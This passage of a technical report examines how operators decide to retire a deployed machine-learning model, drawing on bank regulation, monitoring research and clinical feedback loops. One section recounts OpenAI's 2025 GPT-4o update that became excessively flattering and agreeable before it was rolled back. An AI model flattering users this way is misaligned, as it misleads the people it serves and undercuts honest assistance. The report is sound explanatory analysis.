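### The burden of proof in the middle zone

In the bank-wide amber zone, the Committee puts the burden of proof on the bank, and the bank's capital requirement rises unless it can demonstrate that its model is fundamentally sound. Rule C similarly required evidence to keep the incumbent, but the Committee's penalty is milder because the bank keeps the model while it makes its case.

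The Committee says it has no interest in punishing bad luck, so it sets out what a bank can offer in its defence. The bank should document and explain every exception, including those that occur while its results are still green. It can also test parts of its trading separately to find the source of the problem. The guidance sorts the explanations into four groups:

- **Basic faults**, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly or a programmer dividing by the wrong number. The higher multiplier applies, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider banning the model.
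- **Imprecision**, such as too few categories for bonds of different lengths. Every model has some, so the supervisor should act if this bank's model has more than most.
- **Bad luck or unusual markets**. Some exceptions are the 1% that even an accurate model should produce, and others come from a burst of volatility that nearly every model would miss.
- **Trading during the day**, which changes the positions after the model has made its estimate.

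The supervisor also considers the size of the losses, because a loss far above the value at risk is more worrying than one just above it.

Most of this would work well for other deployed models. If the incumbent has done badly for a month, its team could check for a broken data feed, a type of case the model handles badly, and a change outside the model such as a new form. But a motivated team can nearly always find an excuse. The Committee deals with this by removing most discretion at ten exceptions, when the multiplier rises automatically. It accepts that its tests can't reliably separate good models from bad ones, but it prefers a clear framework to one based purely on judgement.

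### How countries have applied the Basel rules

Canada and Japan have implemented the new market-risk standards, but regulators in Europe and the UK have lost confidence in the attribution test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) makes the test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, so a desk that fails won't automatically lose its model. The Commission says several desks have struggled to pass even when their models may not have been at fault.

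The Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026) proposes a similar three-year period from January 2028, when its rules for internal models take effect. According to the consultation, banks doubt whether the test can always distinguish good models from poor ones and whether its thresholds are set correctly. The Bank wants to keep the test but says it needs more data to set the thresholds.

Sampling noise alone could cause some of the failures. With 250 days of data and roughly normal results, a desk whose true correlation is 0.72 would have a measured correlation below 0.70 about a quarter of the time. It would then lose its model even though its true correlation was in the amber zone.

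US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 but gave no start date. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) explains that the proposal would make the standardised approach the default. A bank could use an internal model only for desks that supervisors had approved, and approval would depend on rigorous quarterly tests.

Many banks now avoid the question by not using an internal model. The Bank of England says surprisingly few firms had planned to adopt one. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised approach. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the planned changes should increase the use of internal models only slightly.

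A bank that uses an internal model has to pay for data and testing, and it risks suddenly needing more capital. It may decide that the savings from the model aren't worth it. Strict retirement rules can therefore discourage organisations from adopting complex models. That may be the right result if the simple method is nearly as good, but the Bank of England evidently thinks the discouragement has gone too far.

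### US guidance on other bank models

The market-risk standards cover only trading. US regulators issue guidance for models more broadly, including those that score loan applicants. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), published with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize banks merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

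The guidance gives no numerical thresholds for poor performance and leaves each bank to set its own. If a model no longer performs as expected, the guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, or adding an overlay (a correction to the model's output). It does not suggest replacing the model with a simpler one, but it mentions comparison with other models as one way to check a model's design, so a bank could cite the guidance to justify keeping a baseline.

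It also recommends *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. This seems especially important for retirement decisions, because the people who know the incumbent system best often built it.

The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A bank that replaced a neural network with such a rule could therefore move the decision outside the guidance, even if the rule made more mistakes.

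### What engineers do when a model fails

Technology companies generally have no outside standard to follow. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning models in products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars. The engineers worked at companies of all sizes, but the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and online forums, so the number who reported a practice does not show how common it is in the industry.

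Six of the 18 said they dealt with faulty models by switching to a simpler, older or retrained version, but the paper does not report how many chose a simpler one. One engineer described a fallback rule with two conditions. If the main model's performance dropped and a second model was still performing within a set range, the company used the second model until someone had repaired the first. The second condition stops the company from switching to a fallback that has also failed.

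Four engineers said their organisations had *service level objectives*, which are commitments to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy for a system that classifies images. If accuracy falls below that level, the system counts as broken, without anyone having to show that the drop is statistically significant.

Most of the thresholds in use were on inputs and outputs, not accuracy, and they produced many false alarms. One engineer said no one knows how to set the alert levels. Another said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had justified getting up at night. False alarms are expected when a company monitors many quantities. If 100 independent checks each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one will go off on about 63% of days. Some teams responded by silencing alerts, which could also hide a real failure.

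Shankar and colleagues also point out that frequent false alarms force teams to maintain more backup models and rules, and that overall accuracy falls if the backups are worse. None of the engineers said their company had found a good way to set alerts, and none reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain a model. One team based its schedule on how long training took, starting a new run every three to four hours, as soon as the last one finished.

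These interviews are from 2021 and 2022, and tools have changed since then. The difficulty of setting alert levels seems less likely to have changed, because it comes more from noisy data and late outcomes than from missing software.

### What hospitals and government agencies advise

In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on AI tools, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). The societies tell hospitals to expect performance to decline and to re-evaluate every tool at least once a year on recent local cases. More frequent checks may be needed for riskier tools, and for any tool after a change of scanner, imaging protocol or software version. In one case, an update to a breast-screening tool changed the share of women it recalled so much that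 staff had to reset its threshold.

A yearly review is a low minimum, because a decline that begins just after one review can go unnoticed until the next. Even so, yearly reviews would be an improvement for many hospitals. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check the accuracy of their AI tools.

Brady and colleagues' most useful advice for retirement decisions is to plan the fallback in advance. A hospital should decide who gets notified when a tool fails, what they will do, and how the department will work while staff investigate. If a tool acts without a radiologist's supervision, staff need a simple way to turn it off. Brady and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to each hospital's AI oversight group, which has to decide case by case what is sufficient.

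For many of these tools, the fallback is a radiologist working without AI. Brady and colleagues warn that radiologists who hand a task over to a tool may lose the skill to do it well when the tool fails. Staff may also get worse at applying a points score if they don't use it. An organisation that relies on a human fallback should therefore have its staff practise the task, and should measure how well they do it.

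General government guidance is even less specific about when to act. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends having ways to replace or switch off AI systems that don't perform as intended, and procedures for decommissioning them safely. It doesn't set a performance level at which an organisation should act.

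The FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans (December 2024) lets the maker of an AI medical device get advance approval for specified updates and the tests each update must pass. Because the guidance aims to make devices easier to modify, it helps a company that wants to repair its model more than a hospital that wants to retire one.

### Two language models that got worse

Two AI companies have published accounts of failures in their language models. In both cases, the company's formal measurements missed the problem, and user complaints helped reveal it.

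On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the positive results over the testers.

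By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It did not wait for a statistical test, and it could act quickly because the old version was still available.

This case supports the practitioners' view that some evidence doesn't fit into a test. A sequential test of user approval might have favoured the flattering model, because users liked it. But the case also shows that judgement can fail, since managers had heard the testers' concerns and released the update anyway. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

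Anthropic's failure took longer to find. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some responses worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and it affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

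Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating late that month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company says its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports looked inconsistent.

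An average can easily hide a fault of this kind. Even if the 0.8% of requests initially misdirected had all received useless answers, overall quality would have fallen by less than 1 point, which is within the noise of one week's comparison in the running example. But individual users could fare much worse, because someone sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Monitoring complaints by user, or accuracy by server, would have been more likely to reveal the problem than a more sophisticated test of the average.

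Neither company replaced its model with a simpler one. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed faulty changes to its systems. For Anthropic, retiring the model would have been a mistake, because the model itself had not changed. (Both accounts come from the companies responsible, which had reasons to present their decisions favourably.)

### How simple thresholds compare with formal tests

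In the running example, a simple threshold works about as well as the 35/55 CUSUM detector, and the operator only has to check weekly accuracy. Suppose the operator adopts a service level objective of 85%, the baseline's accuracy at selection, and retires the incumbent after any week in which its accuracy is lower. While the incumbent's true accuracy is 88%, this rule triggers about once in ten years. After true accuracy falls to 84%, the rule triggers in just over a week on average.

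Because this rule checks only the incumbent, however, the operator will retire the better model just as quickly if harder cases reduce the incumbent's score to 84% and the baseline's to 81%. The engineer's two-condition rule, which also requires the baseline to have scored at least 84% that week, largely prevents this. Such a false retirement then takes more than two years on average, while the real decline in the running example still takes less than two weeks to detect.

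The two-condition rule can still make other mistakes. If the incumbent slips to 85.5% and the baseline stays at 85%, the rule will retire the better model after about five weeks. If the cases become easier and the baseline reaches 91% but the incumbent only 90%, the rule will almost never retire the incumbent, which is now the worse model.

An operator can avoid these errors by dividing the gap between the incumbent and the baseline into zones. Suppose the operator compares the two models every four weeks on 4,000 labelled cases. A baseline lead of less than 0.5 points is green, a lead of 0.5 to 1.5 points is amber, and anything larger is red. The operator retires the incumbent after one red result or two amber results in a row. The table compares this rule with a 50/55 CUSUM set to the same rate of false retirements. It also shows what happens if managers explain away every amber result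 and act only on red.

| Rule | Average wait for a false retirement, models equal | Average detection delay, incumbent 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| Zones, acting on two ambers or one red | 3.4 years | 9 to 12 weeks |
| CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate | 3.4 years | 7 weeks |
| Zones, acting only on red | 57 years | 25 to 28 weeks |
| CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate | 57 years | 13 weeks |

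The zones do fairly well in the first comparison. They take two to five weeks longer than the CUSUM to detect a real decline, which means 20 to 50 extra wrong decisions each time. Those extra errors seem acceptable in exchange for a rule that managers understand and will follow, particularly if they would otherwise ignore the alarm.

Managers' decisions in the amber zone matter more than the choice between zones and CUSUM. With a true deficit of 1 point, about two results in three are amber, so a management team that excuses every amber result will keep the worse model for about six months. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring the incumbent's team to prove that the model is sound, as the Basel Committee does. The operator should also decide in advance which excuses to accept and how many times the team can use them.

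A fixed threshold has error rates even if nobody calculates them. The Basel Committee published the error rates for its exception counts, so banks and supervisors can see that the desk limit will miss many bad models. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed mostly had no such figures for their thresholds. An operator who prefers a simple rule can still test it on past data before relying on it, or simulate how it behaves when the deployed model and the baseline are equally good and when the deployed model is worse by the smallest margin that matters.

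## Whether the two models can be compared after deployment

Every rule so far assumes that the operator soon learns which model was right on each case, and that the answer does not depend on which model made the decisions. In lending, medicine and fraud detection, at least one of these assumptions usually fails.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Customers report most fraudulent card charges days or weeks after they occur, and some medical outcomes take years to become known. Suppose every outcome in the running example arrives 12 weeks after the decision. Evidence then builds up at the usual rate, but it always reflects how the models performed 12 weeks earlier.

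| Rule | Weeks to detect a 1-point deficit, immediate outcomes | Weeks with outcomes 12 weeks late | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35/55 CUSUM | 0.9 | 12.9 | 129 |
| 50/55 CUSUM | 9.2 | 21.2 | 212 |
| New bet each week, shrinking shares | 19 | 31 | 310 |

The 50/55 detector takes ten times as long as the 35/55 detector when outcomes are immediate, but only 1.6 times as long when they arrive late. There is therefore less reason to use the 35/55 detector when outcomes are late, because it tends to retire models that are still ahead.

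An operator who starts shadow scoring only after an alarm waits for outcomes twice. The alarm comes in week 13, the 6,200 new cases take another six weeks to arrive, and their outcomes take 12 more, so the comparison finishes in week 31. An operator who has stored every case's inputs can avoid the second wait by running the baseline, at the alarm, on the 12,000 cases whose outcomes are still pending. Nobody has seen those outcomes, so they are fair evidence even though the cases are old, and the comparison finishes in about week 19.

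*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that, when errors are independent, an anytime-valid guarantee still holds with late outcomes if the length of the delay does not depend on the outcome. The operator bets in the order outcomes arrive and sets the stake for each batch before looking at it.

The delay often depends on the outcome. Suppose fraud comes to light within two weeks, while the operator counts a payment as legitimate only after 12 weeks without a complaint. Each week the baseline flags 100 payments that the deployed model does not, of which 50 are fraudulent and 50 are legitimate, so the two models are equally accurate. But for the first ten weeks of results, every outcome that arrives is a fraud, so the baseline wins every disagreement. Thirty-two straight wins take the $1 bet past $20, which happens within a week. The operator can prevent this by waiting until each case is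 12 weeks old before counting it, even if fraud is found sooner.

Outcome-based monitoring is useless if the outcomes arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that raises an alarm when a model's precision, the share of its warnings that are right, drops by more than 5%. When outcomes were known immediately, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade. When they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

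### What proxies can detect in the meantime

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for outcomes a blind period and scores, from 0 to 1, how far an organisation can rely on its evidence during it. The score combines the share of outcomes that have arrived, their age, the model's accuracy on them, and the similarity between current inputs and older ones. In a simulation of fraud detection without drift, it falls from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.33 after 90 and 0.04 after 180. Solozobov chose the weights and decay rates himself, so the exact figures mean little. His suggestion to check a sample of true outcomes about once a month, instead of waiting four to six months for the full set, is more useful.

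He also lists seven kinds of proxy that an operator could watch during the blind period, and tested three of them on 590,540 online transactions. These were the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs, and its uncertainty. The proxies detected the change in all five monthly windows when he added noise to three inputs, but they detected nothing when he relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate and left the inputs alone.

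The proxies were certain to miss the second change, because they use no labels and the inputs had not changed. That change took the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that were right, down to 0.008. The proxies did detect the noise, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the noise did the model little harm. In the last month the F1 score was 0.123 with the noise and 0.142 without it.

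Disagreement between models is one of the four proxies that Solozobov did not test. An operator with a shadow-scored baseline already has this figure, but it wouldn't help in the running example because the models disagree on 10% of cases both before and after the drift, and only which model is right changes.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, provisionally score each pending case with the model's own stated probabilities. This recovered recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, in some real settings, but it only partly corrected precision. The method is biased when used to compare two models. If a case has two possible outcomes and the incumbent picks the one it gives the higher probability, its probabilities favour its own answer whenever the models disagree. Pending cases with disagreements would therefore always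 count in the incumbent's favour, however bad it had become.

### When only a few cases get a label

Some outcomes stay unknown unless someone pays an expert to check them. If the operator can afford to label a random 100 of each week's 1,000 cases, collecting the 6,200 labelled cases needed to detect a 1-point gap would take 62 weeks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements scarce labels with cheap, unreliable ones:

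1. A second model, such as a large language model, supplies *synthetic labels* for the cases that nobody has checked. The operator calculates the deployed model's average loss against them.
2. For the few cases with true labels, the operator calculates the loss twice, once with the true label and once with the synthetic one.
3. The average difference between those two losses estimates the error that the synthetic labels introduced in step 1, and the operator adds it as a correction.
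4. A confidence sequence turns the running average of these estimates into a lower bound on the model's average risk since monitoring began. The alarm rule is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

In symbols, with a weight w on the synthetic labels,

estimated risk = w × (synthetic loss, unlabelled cases) + (true loss − w × synthetic loss, labelled cases)

The two synthetic terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are very inaccurate. Poor labels only make it noisier, and the method limits this noise by choosing w based on how closely synthetic and true losses have agreed recently.

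The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, with a lenient 25% limit on false alarms. In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from standard benchmarks, which became harder from step 200. Its average risk passed the permitted level at about step 280. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered method raised one at about step 500. The quality of the labeller made a larger difference. With the weights tuned, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labeller and at step 450 with the best, GPT-4.1, whose delay was about a third shorter than with true labels alone. Current models are much stronger, so they would probably shorten the delay further.

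To apply this to retirement, the operator can replace the loss with the difference between the two models' errors. If the labeller is right on a share *a* of the disagreements, the number of true labels required is multiplied by

1 − 0.9 × (2a − 1)²

where 0.9 is the share of cases without a true label. A labeller that is right 80% of the time reduces the wait from 62 weeks to 42, and one that is right 95% of the time reduces it to 17.

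If the operator can choose which cases to check and each case has only two possible answers, the 100 labels are better used on cases where the models disagree. There are about 100 of these a week, so the operator can label them all, as in Balachandran's audits, and finish in six weeks without synthetic labels. Prediction-powered estimates are more useful when the operator can't choose the cases, for example because true outcomes come from routine random inspections.

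### Detecting harm without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no true labels after deployment. It trains a second model to predict, from the inputs alone, how large the first model's error will be. The method can work with poor predictions because it uses them only to flag cases where the error is likely to be high. It uses labelled data from before deployment to set the cut-off for flagging, so that fewer than 20% of flagged cases actually have low error. It raises an alarm when the share of flagged cases rises by more than a set tolerance plus an allowance for sampling noise.

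On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also tested natural shifts by training models to predict income in one US state and applying them to other states and later years. There the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

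The false-alarm guarantee holds only if harmless cases are flagged no more often after deployment than before it. A new group of customers who look risky, but whom the model handles well, would break that assumption. The method's ability to detect a decline also depends on how well errors can be predicted from the inputs. In the running example, a second model trained at selection would predict that the incumbent wins 65% of disagreements. If the inputs look the same after the drift, the prediction stays at 65%, although the true figure is 45%. The prediction-powered method avoids both problems because each week's true labels correct the estimate, which seems well worth collecting a few labels for.

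### How a useful warning makes a model look wrong

Suppose the running example is set in a hospital, and each of the 1,000 weekly cases is a patient who may deteriorate. Nothing has drifted, so the incumbent still leads by 3 points. Staff treat every patient it flags but never see the baseline's warnings. Treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among the patients who receive it. The table shows the 100 patients a week on whom the models disagree.

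| | Only the incumbent warns | Only the baseline warns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate if untreated | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Actually deteriorate | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **Incumbent right : baseline right, if nobody were treated** | **40 : 20** | **25 : 15** | **65 : 35** |
| **Incumbent right : baseline right, in the records** | **20 : 40** | **25 : 15** | **45 : 55** |

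When staff prevent a deterioration that only the incumbent predicted, the incumbent's correct warning looks like a false alarm and the baseline's missed warning looks correct. Suppose both models also flag another 40 patients a week who would have deteriorated. If staff prevent 20 of those deteriorations, both models appear wrong about 20 patients they flagged correctly. The hospital's records then match the "After drift" column of the running example exactly, with the incumbent at 84% and the baseline at 85%.

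Yet the incumbent prevents 40 deteriorations a week. If the hospital retired it and staff acted on the baseline's warnings instead, 12 or 13 more patients would deteriorate each week. Collecting more data of this kind would only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer.

Switching would also reverse the bias. With the baseline in use and the incumbent in shadow, the incumbent would appear to win 72 or 73 of every 100 recorded disagreements. Whichever model staff act on looks worse than it is, so an operator who trusted the records could switch back and forth indefinitely.

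*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same mechanism in a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the bias grows as a model gets better at improving outcomes.

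Acting on a forecast can also make it look more accurate. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor forecast, more of those patients die, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep its measured performance after deployment while its use harms patients, and that a fall in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that its use helps them. If staff act on a model's predictions, an operator deciding whether to retire it can't rely on its measured performance after deployment, whether good or bad.

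### Monitoring the patients nobody treated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that an operator can monitor a model's calibration using only untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody has altered. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match how often the bad outcome occurs. Overall accuracy among these patients is misleading because most of them are low-risk.

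This is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded information, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. Under the second, doctors can use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. Their CUSUM chart, with a 20% limit on false alarms, began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The mix of patients and the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs had both changed during the pandemic, so a real decline in the model's performance is plausible.

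A decline in the model's performance can be harder to detect when staff trust its predictions. In one simulation, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients. Detection took much longer because hardly any of the most affected patients were left untreated.

The method is less helpful for comparing two models. In the hospital example, leaving out treated patients removes all 60 disagreements in which only the incumbent warned. In the remaining 40, the incumbent was right 25 times and the baseline 15 times, but these are only the cases in which the incumbent advised against treatment.

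Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several monitors in simulations of a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A monitor that ignored the feedback was the fastest to detect a fall in performance that affected every patient, because the apparent precision had already dropped once staff began acting on the predictions. In other scenarios it was among the slowest, so its speed in that one case is not a good reason to use it.

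### Loans that nobody made

In lending, the incumbent's decisions determine which outcomes are observed at all, because a lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it accepts them, as Prati and de Faria note.

Suppose the two models disagree on 100 loan applications a week, and the incumbent approves 50 of them. Thirty of those borrowers repay and 20 default, so the incumbent is right 30 times and the baseline 20. The incumbent rejects the other 50 applicants, whom the baseline would have approved, so the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid. If all of them would have repaid, the baseline is right 70 times in total and the incumbent 30, but if all would have defaulted, the incumbent is right 80 times and the baseline 20.

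Waiting longer doesn't narrow that range. Comparing the models only on approved loans, as a dashboard would, means assuming that the missing half doesn't matter. The range is narrow enough to be useful only if the incumbent rejects very few applicants whom the baseline would accept.

### Randomising, alternating and reweighting

The most reliable remedy is to withhold all warnings for a random subset of patients, which could be 10%, and score both models on their outcomes. In the example, about 700 such patients would usually be enough to show that the incumbent is still ahead, and they would arrive in seven weeks. About 28 of them would deteriorate because their warnings were withheld. Detecting a 1-point gap would take 62 weeks and cause up to 250 such deteriorations. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises this ethical problem, which becomes more serious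 once clinicians rely on a tool and its use is the standard of care.

Randomising only the patients on whom the models disagree looks like a better design. Patients whom both models flag still get treated, and for the 100 a week on whom they disagree, the hospital follows the incumbent's advice or the baseline's at random. It then compares the share of patients who deteriorate, which is 35% under the incumbent's advice and 47.5% under the baseline's. About 380 patients would usually be enough, so the trial would take less than four weeks and cause about 24 extra deteriorations. Every patient gets the advice of a model that the hospital would be willing to use, which is easier to defend than withholding advice. This design measures the effect on patients, not accuracy, so the hospital also has to count the harm and cost of needless treatment.

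A lender can compare the two models by approving one in ten of the contested rejections, or five loans a week. If 70% of those applicants would repay, then after 20 weeks the lender could estimate the gap between the models with a standard error of about half a point, and about 30 borrowers would have defaulted. Some of those borrowers would be worse off than if the lender had rejected them.

Where randomising individuals is impractical, the operator can alternate the models by week or by ward, in random order. This *switch-back* design relies on one period not affecting the next, which is doubtful if staff take time to change their habits. Events such as a flu outbreak also affect a whole week at once, so 12 weeks of alternation may provide closer to 12 independent observations than 12,000. Moving wards to the baseline one at a time limits the damage if the baseline is worse, but makes it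 harder to separate the effect of the switch from other changes over the same months.

*Off-policy estimates* use existing records to infer what would have happened under other decisions. The usual method weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. If staff treated 54 of the 60 patients whom only the incumbent flagged, the remaining six would each count ten times to represent all 60. The estimate would be about three times as noisy as one from observing all 60 untreated. It would also be wrong if staff had left those six untreated because they looked well in a way the records don't show.

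Feng and colleagues point out that observational data cannot confirm the assumptions behind this weighting. One assumption is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. This is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because staff then follow the model more closely. In lending, the assumption fails completely for applicants whom the incumbent always rejects. Randomisation solves both problems because the hospital or lender sets the probabilities itself. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, however, randomised data sped up detection when the change affected patients receiving the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected the other patients.

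### Cases that overlap or repeat

Han and Qu's monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on uncontaminated data. In a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues found that one cause was overlap between consecutive forecasts, which shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. They simulated 60 streams in which the model was correct and nothing changed. When every forecast had fresh outcomes, 2 or 3 of the 60 streams produced a false alarm, about what a 5% limit allows, but 58 or 59 did when the outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms.

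On real data, the same spacing cut the alarm rate from about 65% to about 4%. This supports the explanation, but real streams also have other kinds of dependence, so it doesn't prove that spaced data are safe in general.

Deployed systems often produce overlapping outcomes. A hospital that calculates each patient's 30-day risk every morning gets outcome windows that share 29 of their 30 days. If only the baseline is right about one patient on 32 consecutive mornings, that patient alone takes the $1 bet past $20. The remedy is to keep one score per patient per outcome window, or to enlarge the standard error. If each patient supplies five scores and those scores have a correlation of 0.5, the sample must grow by a factor of

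1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The 6,200 cases become 18,600, or nearly 19 weeks of data.

Han and colleagues found that an updating forecaster adapted to a lasting change so quickly that its errors soon looked normal, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. Yet when outcomes arrived with realistic delays, the updating forecaster did worse than the frozen copy in 29 of 30 comparisons. An operator whose deployed model updates itself should therefore shadow-score a frozen copy as well as the baseline.

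### When a language model is the judge

Many language-model systems have no recorded outcome. Nobody marks a chatbot's answer right or wrong, so operators often use another language model to pick the better of two answers.

Random mistakes by the judge only make the comparison slower. A judge that picks the better answer in 80% of disagreements shrinks the baseline's 1-point lead to 0.6 points, which raises the number of cases required from 6,200 to about 17,000.

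A judge that favours one model distorts the comparison more. Suppose it prefers the incumbent's longer, more polished answers. It awards the incumbent 20% of the disagreements that the baseline should win, but makes the opposite mistake only 5% of the time. The baseline's score in a typical week falls from 55 out of 100 to about 46, and the incumbent appears to lead by 0.75 points. If the supplier then updates the judge and the two error rates swap, the baseline appears to lead by 2.25 points. The measured gap has moved by 3 points, as much as the incumbent's original lead, although neither model has changed.

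The correction step in prediction-powered monitoring protects against both problems if people label a random sample of the same cases every week. It re-estimates the judge's errors as they occur, so a new version of the judge makes the estimate noisier but not biased. But the published test used benchmark questions with known answers, and people often disagree about which of two open-ended answers is better. Operators should also keep the judge on one version, hide which model wrote which answer, and rescore a set of human-judged answers before accepting any update.

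The feedback problem also arises in conversations, because after the first reply the user is responding to the incumbent's words. A baseline run in shadow can therefore only continue conversations that the incumbent started. A fair test of whole conversations has to assign users to models at random, which loses the advantage of scoring both models on the same cases.

### Which rules still work

Changing the rule helps with some of these failures but not with others.

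| Failure | Rules that still work | Data that would settle the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Late outcomes | All of them, later | Stored inputs, with every case counted at the same age |
| Few labels | All of them, more slowly | Labels on the disagreements |
| Staff act on the predictions | None | Random assignment of advice |
| No outcomes for rejected cases | None, unless contested rejections are rare | Random approvals |
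| Overlapping or repeated cases | Scheduled reviews with corrected standard errors | One score per person per outcome window |
| Biased or changing judge | None | Human labels on a random sample each week |

When outcomes arrive late, expected-cost rules have a small advantage because they can allow for what may have happened since the last observed outcome. If the weekly chance of failure is 1%, an incumbent known to be sound 12 weeks ago has an 11% chance of having failed by now.

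When staff act on a model's predictions, the resulting feedback can lead even the most cautious rule to retire the better model. In the hospital example, Rule A, which retires the incumbent only on strong evidence that the baseline is better, would make this mistake 80% of the time after 6,200 cases. Rule C would make it at the first review almost every time. An operator whose staff act on the predictions should therefore pay for randomised data before paying for a more sophisticated test.

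If the operator can't randomise, it can run both models silently for a few weeks before launch, with staff seeing neither model's output. The outputs then can't affect the outcomes used to compare the models, but the comparison can't detect later drift. Checking for drift would require another silent period, during which patients or customers would lose any benefit the deployed model provides.

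## How deployed models degrade and whether simple models last longer

The best rule for retirement depends on how deployed models decline. A changepoint detector is designed for sudden failures, while regular reviews may be enough to catch slow ones. If the decline is seasonal, the model will recover, so retiring it may be a mistake. A decline in the incumbent matters less if the baseline declines with it, so it is important to know whether simple models last longer.

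### A simulation in which most models got worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that models got worse with age in 91% of their tests. The tests paired four types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The models were ridge regression (a linear method), a random forest and gradient boosting (both of which combine many decision trees), and a neural network. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and 11 share prices.

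Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random later date. They then divided the later error by the error at launch.

Some models got worse gradually. Others did well for a year or more and then failed abruptly, with no visible change in the data. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the gap between the best and worst deployments widened. Some errors also rose and fell over the year, even for clinic and airport delays, whose raw data didn't look seasonal.

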